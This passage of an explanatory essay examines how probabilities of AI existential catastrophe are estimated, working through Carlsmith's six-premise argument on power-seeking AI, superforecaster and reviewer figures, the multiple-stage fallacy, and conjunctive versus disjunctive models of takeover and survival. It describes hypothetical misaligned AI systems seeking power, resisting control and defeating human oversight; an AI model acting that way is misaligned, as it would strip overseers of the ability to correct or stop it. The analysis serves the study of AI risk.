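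But a sceptic who halves all six probabilities may have only one doubt, such as that people who worry about AI tend to exaggerate. That doubt might justify dividing the overall probability by two, or by ten, but it shouldn't automatically count six times. It also makes no sense as a reason to halve some of the premises. Halving premise 6 means believing that permanent disempowerment by machines would probably not be a catastrophe. Somebody could hold that view, but it is a view about what makes the future valuable, and suspecting people of exaggeration doesn't support it.

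Evidence can also remove a doubt altogether. Carlsmith gave the first two premises a joint probability of 52 percent in 2021. By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled famous mathematical problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, and companies were selling agents that plan and finish software tasks which would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue about how much strategic awareness these systems have, but premise 1 only had to come true by 2070, and it looks true already or close to it. Premise 2 looks even more certain, since companies are competing to build agents and customers are paying for them. The remaining doubt is whether some less strategic kind of system will do the work better.

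If we treat both premises as settled, the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10 percent. This assumes that the other four figures stay where they were, and the early arrival of capable AI is itself a reason to revisit them. One of Carlsmith's grounds for hope on premise 3 was that fifty years is a long time in which to learn how to control a system's objectives. Anyone who now believes that such systems are nearly here has lost most of those fifty years. On the other hand, researchers can now test their methods on capable systems instead of imagining them, which might make premise 3 less likely.

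### Other forecasts of the same premises

Twelve people reviewed the report at Open Philanthropy's invitation, and most gave their own probability for each premise. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of just under 3 percent.

The reviewers answered the same questions, so we can see where they disagree. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, yet he put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 75 percent. His estimate is so low almost entirely because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1 percent and premise 5 a probability of 0.5 percent. Replacing both figures with Carlsmith's 40 percent would raise Thorstad's total by a factor of 32,000, to about 0.7 percent.

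The philosopher David Wallace also arrived at a low figure, 2 percent, but his was low because he gave premise 1 only a 10 percent chance. He was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premises 4 and 5. If premise 1 is now taken as true and his other figures are unchanged, the chance that humanity is disempowered by 2070 becomes 17 percent. Someone with a low total estimate can therefore still be quite worried about the other premises, and a discount based on slow progress in AI no longer applies once that progress happens.

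A more organised test followed in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the premises to superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. The superforecaster figures below are the medians of those final answers.

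| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did. Their figures for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. For premises 4 to 6 they multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25 percent. So they expected people to build these systems and have trouble making them safe, but also to contain the damage. Their figures imply a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and a 0.5 percent chance that it goes on to disempower humanity.

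Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards theirs. The written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he was unsure how well a good record on short-range questions predicts accuracy on a question about 2070. He also regards premise 6 as largely an ethical question, on which skilled forecasters have no special authority.

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall figure was 1 percent. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. Ana gives them 20 and 100 percent, Ben gives them 100 and 20, and Carla gives them 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and those medians multiply to 4 percent. But the forecasters' own totals are 20, 20 and 4 percent, so the median total is 20 percent.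 The gap in the real data might have a similar cause, or the forecasters might have trusted an overall impression more than their arithmetic.

The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected APS systems by about 2030, gave the steps probabilities that multiply to 44 percent, yet he put the overall risk at 65 percent. He worried that multiplying probabilities this way gives answers that are too low.

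### Three ways to get too low a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, named this worry the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which gave Trump about a 2 percent chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 74 percent. On Silver's figures it should have been 25 percent, the chance of passing the last two stages.

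This is suggestive, but it is only one case, and things with a 2 percent chance do happen. Traders in the markets also had an advantage over Silver, because they knew how Trump had won, by what margins and against whom, whereas Silver had to picture it in advance. The example is useful because of Yudkowsky's account of how such estimates go wrong, which separates three errors that can occur independently.

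When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may fail to update on the earlier ones. If Trump has won four stages, voters like him more than Silver had thought, so he is more likely to win the fifth and sixth. Even someone who knows the rule about conditional probabilities can break it, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one.

Forecasters could easily estimate premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument without assuming that the earlier premises hold. Someone who gives it a low figure probably trusts companies and governments to contain a dangerous system. But premise 5 applies only if those companies and governments have already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage, which is a reason to trust them less. However, Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure might provoke a worldwide response, even a ban on some systems, that would be out of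 the question beforehand. A forecaster has to weigh both effects, and a low figure for premise 5 doesn't prove that they failed to do so.

People are also reluctant to call a step nearly certain. Suppose a claim has a 90 percent probability and somebody splits it into ten necessary steps. The steps must average about 99 percent each to give the right total. A forecaster who is wary of overconfidence and gives each step only 90 percent will arrive at 35 percent, or 4 percent with thirty steps. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more steps, without giving any step a probability that looks unreasonable.

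Forecasters who prefer middling probabilities can also make the total too high. If Thorstad is right that premise 3 has a one in a thousand chance of being true, a forecaster who is embarrassed to go that low and writes 20 percent overestimates the risk by a factor of 200.

Lastly, people treat optional steps as required. A product of steps gives the probability that the disaster happens along one particular path, whereas

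P(disaster) = P(disaster with every step true) + P(disaster with some step false).

Carlsmith accepts that his 5 percent is a lower bound because it leaves out some cases. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Somebody might deploy a dangerous one by accident, even though it did not look attractive. A system that falls short of his definition might still seek power. He adds a percentage point or two for these cases, and says that the size of this addition is not based on any principle.

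### In defence of multiplying

There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

This is the chain rule, a theorem of probability that holds for any number of steps, however closely they depend on one another. Each of the errors Yudkowsky describes concerns the numbers people put into the formula, or the assumption that the conclusion requires A, B and C at all. Commenters under his essay complained that the word "fallacy" obscures this, because critics can use it to dismiss an estimate for having many stages without showing that any of the numbers is wrong.

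Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and Yudkowsky's other target, had a similar complaint. He had estimated his own chance of being revived through cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers each charge. He had stated in a footnote to his original estimate that each probability was conditional on everything above it going right. He had looked for other routes to revival and judged them far less likely than the main one. He also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the answer had passed a threshold he had set beforehand, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

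Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and reason as though they had happened. He also admits that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75 percent chance of failure. A breakdown at least makes such a mistake visible, and he corrected it.

He argues for the method by saying that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many website visitors will buy something, a company estimates the share who get through each stage and multiplies. He reports that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a company can count how many people went from one page to the next last month, and nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's premises. Forecasting tournaments are a closer comparison. In the discussion of a Facebook post by Kaufman, a commenter who had taken part in the tournament that produced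 the first superforecasters recalled that the top performers constantly broke questions into steps. That is one person's memory, though, and the tournament's questions covered only the next year or so.

Carlsmith points out that compressing an argument into one or two premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. For "AI takes over the world" to be true, for example, someone has to build the system and have a reason to deploy it, and everyone has to fail to stop it.

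In the report, he took some precautions against the fallacy. In an appendix, he restates the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He also recasts it as a case for humanity being fine, in case the pessimistic wording had influenced him. The answers agree, but as he says, this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

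### People also overrate conjunctions

Well-known psychological research seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's view. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins slightly less often (0.9<sup>7</sup> is about 48 percent). They appear to have started from the 90 percent and not reduced it enough for the number of draws.

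Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a stronger effect with stories. In a study published in 1983, they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the year ahead. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average was higher, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the story easier to believe.

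These findings are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy. Bar-Hillel's subjects and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters judged a conjunction as a whole and overestimated its probability, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with people who judge the parts separately, multiply, and may underestimate it. Breaking a story into steps helps keep people from being carried away by it, but they may then give the steps probabilities that are too low. Which mistake is larger will vary with the person and the question.

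Multiplying was also certain to give the right answer for the marbles, because the chance of red on each draw was exactly 90 percent whatever had happened before. In an argument about AI, someone has to estimate every figure, and the chance that one step holds depends on whether the others do.

When a direct estimate is higher than the product of the steps, the size of the gap is not evidence for either figure. Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65 percent may be better than his product of 44 percent if he was too cautious about the steps, or worse if a vivid story inflated his overall impression. The sensible response is to look for the step responsible. In his case no single step can explain the gap, since even raising premise 3 from 75 percent to certainty would bring the product to only 58 percent. So either he thought several of his figures for the steps were too low, or he was thinking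 of disasters that the six premises leave out.

### Two estimates just under 3 percent

Two recent estimates are useful test cases because they are almost equal but were made in different ways, and people have said that one of them involves the fallacy.

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2025) estimates the chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040. He wrote the essay after a public debate with Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at about 50 percent and had listed eleven claims that would let somebody reject the case for doom. Robins gives a 15 percent chance that human-level AI does not arrive by 2040, 30 percent that intelligence brings moral goodness with it, 20 percent that humans would spot a misaligned system and stop it, 50 percent that the most powerful AI does not try to conquer the universe, and 20 percent that researchers can align superintelligence. He gives 1 percent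 to each of three other claims, such as that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence.

The chance that all eight of these fail is about 18 percent. Robins's baseline is higher, at 30.63 percent, because he includes a route outside that chain. He thinks even an aligned superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of leading to a bad future, for example because of the people who control it. Applying that 20 percent to every branch where the AI turns out well-behaved brings the total to within a tenth of a point of his baseline. Leaving out these routes would have lowered his estimate by 12 percentage points, so he avoided the error of treating optional steps as required, at least in this respect.

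Robins then gets the low number in his title by multiplying the baseline by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments are not behaving as if they expected to die. Together these divide the baseline by about eleven. A commenter named Jason pointed out that the three multipliers largely determine the result, since even a baseline of 100 percent would give only 9 percent.

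There is also a mistake in the arithmetic. Robins calls the three multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how likely some evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and it applies to the odds of the claim, which are the probability for it divided by the probability against it. The calculation should run as follows:

- The baseline odds are 0.3063 / 0.6937 = 0.44.
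- Multiplied by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09, they become 0.040.
- Converted back to a probability, that is 0.040 / 1.040, or about 3.8 percent.

Done this way, the ceiling of 9 percent disappears as well. A baseline of 99 percent would fall only to about 90 percent.

The multipliers are open to doubt. Robins's superforecaster figure of 0.12 percent comes from a 2023 study, and another commenter pointed out that its organisers had deliberately sought forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's premises in the same year gave 1 percent. The third multiplier rested on developers' apparent calm in mid-2025, which is weaker evidence now that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent. Without that multiplier, the answer would be about 6 percent.

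Robins's steps give 31 percent, and the heavy discounting comes from his distrust of his own reasoning, so his estimate is not really an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Such distrust can be reasonable, but he applies it as three separate discounts, and the superforecasters had presumably already accounted for the failure of past doomsday predictions.

The second estimate belongs to a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The review splits the danger into five steps:

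| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Failing that, better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| Failing that, near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Failing that, AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

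The figures in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog finds even this low figure horrifying and wants far more work on alignment.

Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote a long reply. Harms grants that the blogger both knows about the fallacy and says he has made each step conditional on the failure of the others, but argues that the blogger commits all three errors anyway.

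The complaint about conditioning matters most for the estimate. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so the better methods in the next row are less likely to work. If those have failed too, a lot has already gone wrong by the time people must notice a near miss and agree to shut AI down. If he therefore lowered the chance that better methods work from 70 to 40 percent and the chance of a shutdown from 60 to 40 percent, the total would triple, to 7.8 percent. Harms does not show that these figures are right, and Bentham's Bulldog may have made the adjustment already. But the total is sensitive to this kind of adjustment, which people find hard to make.

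Harms also objects to a passage in which the blogger defends his caution by taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by general experience of similar claims instead of by its details. The reply is an example in which the same habit makes the danger look larger. Imagine splitting the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year one knows nothing about. The risk over the century comes out at 63 percent. Multiplication has now made survival look unlikely, because survival is what the example splits into steps. (Soares thinks that this is the correct way round, and that survival is the outcome which needs many things to go right.)

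Using general uncertainty in this way produces a number that depends heavily on how many steps are listed, so it is not a measure of the risk. Someone who knew nothing about the blogger's five steps and gave each a 50 percent chance would get 3.1 percent, which is close to his considered answer. The same method would give 12.5 percent for three steps and 0.1 percent for ten.

Harms says the 2.6 percent estimate omits catastrophes in which people use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single system goes rogue among many safe ones, or humans gradually lose influence without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had accounted for some of these by assigning about 8 percent to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. That brings his total to more than 10 percent, so quoting 2.6 percent as his p(doom) leaves out most of the risk he believes in.

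His fourth step also matters for policy. In the formula for deciding whether to act, p was the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but the 2.6 percent includes a 60 percent chance that people see the danger and shut AI down. Without that shutdown, the blogger's other figures give 6.5 percent. Harms makes a similar point about the first step, where the 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the chance of a worldwide ban. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises also allow for people responding to warnings. All these totals are lower because people might respond, so a government that considered one too low to justify preparing a shutdown would be relying on a response it had decided not to prepare.

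## Arguments in which there are several routes to disaster or survival

Carlsmith's six premises describe a single path to catastrophe. A disjunctive argument describes several paths, any one of which is enough for the conclusion to hold. As EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a conjunction is at most as likely as its least likely step, while a disjunction is at least as likely as its most likely route. Many real risks combine the two, because each route has steps of its own.

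The easiest way to find the chance that at least one route leads to disaster is to work out the chance that none does and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent, so that one occurring makes no difference to the chance of another, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

If five independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. This is lower than the 50 percent given by adding the five chances, because addition counts cases more than once when two or more routes occur together.

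If a sceptic rejects one of the five routes, the other four still give a total probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34 percent. Rejecting four of the five still leaves 10 percent. But the sceptic may instead doubt something that all five routes require, such as AI becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. If the sceptic therefore divides each route's probability by ten, the total is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9 percent.

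The argument easily survives the loss of one route, but a doubt that applies to every route lowers the total probability in almost the same proportion as it lowers each route's. People who argue this way often answer an objection to one scenario by describing another. That is a fair reply to someone who finds the first scenario far-fetched, but not to someone whose objection applies to both.

### Lists of routes

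Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician whose new institute Gowers supports, co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper sorts the ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing. Its five categories are no one, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI itself.

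They illustrate the categories with stories. In the unintended case, robots gain legal rights and outcompete people until solar panels replace farmland and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, rival countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and a small violation grows into a world war.

Any such event fits at least one category, and Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first one that fits so that the categories don't overlap. This means the probabilities can be added, so five categories at 10 percent each would total 50 percent. But Critch and Tsimerman wrote the list to answer people who ask "But how?", not to calculate a p(doom).

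They point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive, which affects the value of preventing any one. In the example with independent routes, completely closing one lowers the risk from 41 to 34 percent. The risk falls by 6.6 percentage points rather than 10 because another route would sometimes have led to disaster anyway. If the other four routes had a 50 percent chance each, closing the 10 percent route would lower the total by only 0.6 points. A longer list therefore raises p, the probability of disaster, but lowers the fraction of the risk that somebody working on a single route can remove.

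Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists bad outcomes short of extinction, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, a few people taking power, and a shift in the balance of power towards authoritarian countries. The last is a "hot mess", in which many smaller harms add up and nobody can point to a single cause. The author guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will probably be in this way.

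The essay also warns that blocking one route to disaster can make another more likely. Restricting access to the most capable models might stop a terrorist from building a weapon, but it would also give more power to the few people who still had access. This makes it hard to judge an action's effect on the overall risk by looking at only one route.

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, listed autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy AI. They treat these as pathways that interact, since competition may weaken safeguards and a badly run organisation may give a system too much access. For this reason they decline to combine the pathways into one probability. They do offer an identity that holds however the pathways interact:

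P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe).

The last term covers humans gradually and permanently losing their influence without a sudden disaster. A sceptic who believes humanity would recover from any AI disaster has a reason to lower the first term, but needs a separate reason to lower the second.

### Does survival need everything to go right?

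Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small because it treats disaster, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs many conditions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) observes that assigning about 50 percent to each of six necessary steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 64, whereas assigning it to each of six routes, any one of which is enough, pushes the answer towards 63 in 64.

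Carlsmith restates the argument as a case for humanity being fine, but Soares thinks the structure is unchanged, because humanity is still fine if any one of the premises fails. Soares wants to see the estimate compared with an argument in which humanity survives only if several conditions are all met.

Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is good at it. If these conditions have chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent and the chance of disaster is 77.5 percent. Soares says these are not his own numbers. His own quick figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to a 69 percent chance of disaster, and he thought even that was too low.

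In 2022 Soares set out a longer list of requirements for survival. There must be a way to use advanced AI to prevent other systems from destroying the world. Researchers must solve the technical problems in time, and the organisation that builds the AI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one and keep its methods from leaking. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent, so he was not making an "even if" argument. He also said that several people had misread him as saying that the chance of ruin is small but worth worrying about because the harm is so great.

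As a matter of logic, "survival requires A, B and C" means the same as "disaster follows if A, B or C fails", so the disagreement is about whether each item is really necessary. Suppose the three conditions in Soares's example are independent, but an easy alignment problem would be enough by itself, and if the problem is hard, then time and a good research culture would together be enough. The chance of survival is now

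1 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.60) = 82.5 percent.

The same three probabilities gave 22.5 percent when survival needed all the conditions. Soares accepts that some of his requirements can make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might reduce the need for well-run organisations. One of his readers objected that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such systems usually failed, an unmet requirement would often lead to a lesser disaster.

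Carlsmith answers that arguments really do differ in how conjunctive they are, and that a good breakdown should show how conjunctive each one is. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and that soon afterwards lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, the prediction really does have several parts, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. He also doubts that his premises miss many routes to the kind of catastrophe he is estimating. He says that almost any story in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

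This is a good defence of his later premises, which are close to being part of the outcome. It is weaker for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive, because Carlsmith admits that people might fail even if alignment were easy.

The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly complained in his review of the report that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine a particular AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. He thinks readers should instead ask how humanity could reach a position in which nobody will ever deploy a system that would, much as a board-game player looks for a position from which they can expect to win.

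Having many developers could make the total risk much higher than the risk from any one of them. If 20 developers each have an independent 3 percent chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 46 percent. A reader thinking of a typical developer might estimate the risk at 3 percent. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30 percent, but he expected to put the risk from AI by all routes at 35 to 40 percent.

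Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would mean accounting for misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but maintained that even someone estimating only the chance of catastrophe has to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent one.

### Two routes that share their first steps

*The Economics of p(doom)* has a formula in which some probabilities multiply and others combine as alternatives. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Let p<sub>2</sub> be the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p<sub>3</sub> the chance that, if it does, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Finally, p<sub>4</sub> is the chance that an AI whose goals were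 good at first is not corrigible, which means that its goals will not adapt when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. Then

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>.

This can also be written as

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> × [1 − (1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>)].

The part in square brackets gives the probability of at least one of two routes, and both routes depend on the two steps outside the brackets. The first five columns below come from three illustrative scenarios in the paper. The last two columns apply a different sceptical discount to each.

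| Arrival | Takeover | Bad goals from the start | Goals go wrong later | p(doom) | If goals never go wrong later | If takeover is ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 1.5% |

Rejecting the second route leaves roughly half to two-thirds of the risk, but lowering the probability of takeover reduces the risk from both routes by the same factor. To test how far the argument can be discounted before it fails, it therefore makes sense to start with the probabilities of arrival and takeover. The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total, according to the paper.

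### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start with routes to survival rather than disaster. They call each way humanity could survive the arrival of powerful AI a survival story, and think there are four main ones.

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The recent pace of progress counts against this, as does the amount of money and talent going into the field. AI might not even need to be superintelligent to be a threat, if millions of human-level systems ran much of the economy and the world's weapons.
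- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Countries would have to agree on the danger, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. A frightening accident might bring them to an agreement.
- In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but have no goal that gives them a reason to destroy us. They need not love humanity, and indifference might be enough. But they would compete with people for resources and might resist attempts to control them.
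- In oversight, some powerful systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Human inspectors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and even small risks build up if people have to go on succeeding for thousands of years.

Each story gets a probability on the supposition that the stories before it have failed. The 50 percent for oversight in one of the paper's examples, for instance, is the chance that oversight works when there has been no plateau and alignment has failed. Then

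P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. An argument that lists several routes to survival is therefore a conjunctive argument for doom, with the same form as the five-row estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. The paper works through several sets of figures.

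| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Puts most hope in alignment | Puts most hope in a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that disagreements which look reasonable for each story lead to enormous disagreements about the total. The pessimist puts the chance of destruction at 65.61 percent, which is 6,561 times the optimist's 0.01 percent. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, saying that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The pessimist's chance of survival is about 34 percent, so the optimist's is only about 2.9 times as high.

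They make a second slip in the risk range for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a probability of 5 to 25 percent. They put the risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent (0.75<sup>4</sup>). The 24 percent figure would be correct for five stories instead of four.

The stories also suggest different policies, which can work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity.

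We can illustrate this with invented numbers, starting from the moderate optimist's estimates. If better safety tools raise the chance that oversight works from 50 to 60 percent but lower the chance of a ban from 50 to 30 percent, the risk rises from 6.25 to 7 percent. If the tools don't change the chance of a ban, the risk falls to 5 percent. The philosophers recommend preparing to turn any accident that does happen into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

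### Does moderate optimism leave a 5 percent risk?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that moderate views about the four stories leave at least a 5 percent chance of destruction. The moderate optimist, who gives each story a 50 percent chance, gets 6.25 percent, which is only just above that threshold. The chance of destruction falls to 4.9 percent if each story has a 53 percent chance, 2.6 percent at 60 percent, and 0.8 percent at 70 percent. It is hard to see why 50 percent should count as moderate and 60 percent should not.

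Cappelen and colleagues also offer a calculation with two stages. If there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus saves us, there is at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction under 5 percent, alignment and oversight must then together have at least a 75 percent chance of saving us. Cappelen and colleagues call this quite a strong attitude, but it requires only moderate confidence in each story. Two stories with a 50 percent chance each already give 75 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), and two plateaus with about a 55 percent chance each give the 80 percent.

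On the other hand, people may overestimate the chances of the later survival stories. If the world has failed to agree on a ban and failed to align its AI, oversight probably has a less than even chance of working. If the four probabilities are 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, falling as the failures accumulate, the risk is 17 percent. A 50 percent chance of a technical plateau also looks high if the systems in Carlsmith's first premise are already here or close. Cutting that chance to 10 percent and leaving the others at 50 gives a risk of 11 percent.

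Five percent is a reasonable estimate, but the paper does not establish it as a minimum. An optimist can reach a lower figure without giving any story a probability that looks extreme. The strong optimist's estimate of 0.01 percent is much harder to defend, because it requires 90 percent confidence in oversight after everything else has gone wrong.

The period each estimate covers also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and Jones's model puts the danger about ten years away. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 2,000 years would be about 0.26 percent per century. The real risk is unlikely to be so even, and much of it may come early, but a government would need to estimate how much of it falls in this decade before using the 5 percent figure to set this decade's budget.

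### An upper bound and a lower bound

The four stories might not be the only ones. *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung's commentary on the paper, describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. Humans cannot control them, but no single system can take over because the others would stop it. This scenario involves neither a plateau nor alignment, and it hardly counts as oversight if people are not the ones detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

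People who leave out a survival story overestimate the risk, so Dung regards the product of the four failure probabilities as an upper bound. A fifth story with a 20 percent chance of saving humanity after the others fail would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25 percent to 5 percent, and one with a 50 percent chance would lower it to 3.1 percent.

An obvious repair is to add a story called "anything else". Dung replies that this makes the list complete in logic without helping anyone to estimate the total, because people cannot judge the chance of an outcome when they have no idea what it might involve. (The same difficulty affects the "hot mess" on Windows on Theory's list of failures, although that category does at least describe how the harm would build up.)

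Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness. They miss other paths to disaster, so they give only a lower bound on the risk. Dung proposes using both methods and concluding that the true risk lies between the two results. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Carlsmith's estimates show how this test might work. His original estimate of 5 percent is below the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent, but his later estimate of more than 10 percent is above it. Someone who found both the later estimate and the four coin tosses convincing would have to give up one of them.

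Different definitions might explain the conflict, but different dates do not, since a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years. Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as having survived if AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. In response to another commentator, Kate Vredenburgh, they also concede that their definition of destruction leaves out futures in which people survive with very low welfare. Their figure could therefore be too low for existential catastrophe in the broader sense, even if it is too high for destruction as they define it.

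The bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. If Thorstad is right that Carlsmith's third premise is almost certainly false, the 5 percent figure is far too high to be a lower bound, even if Carlsmith left out many other routes.

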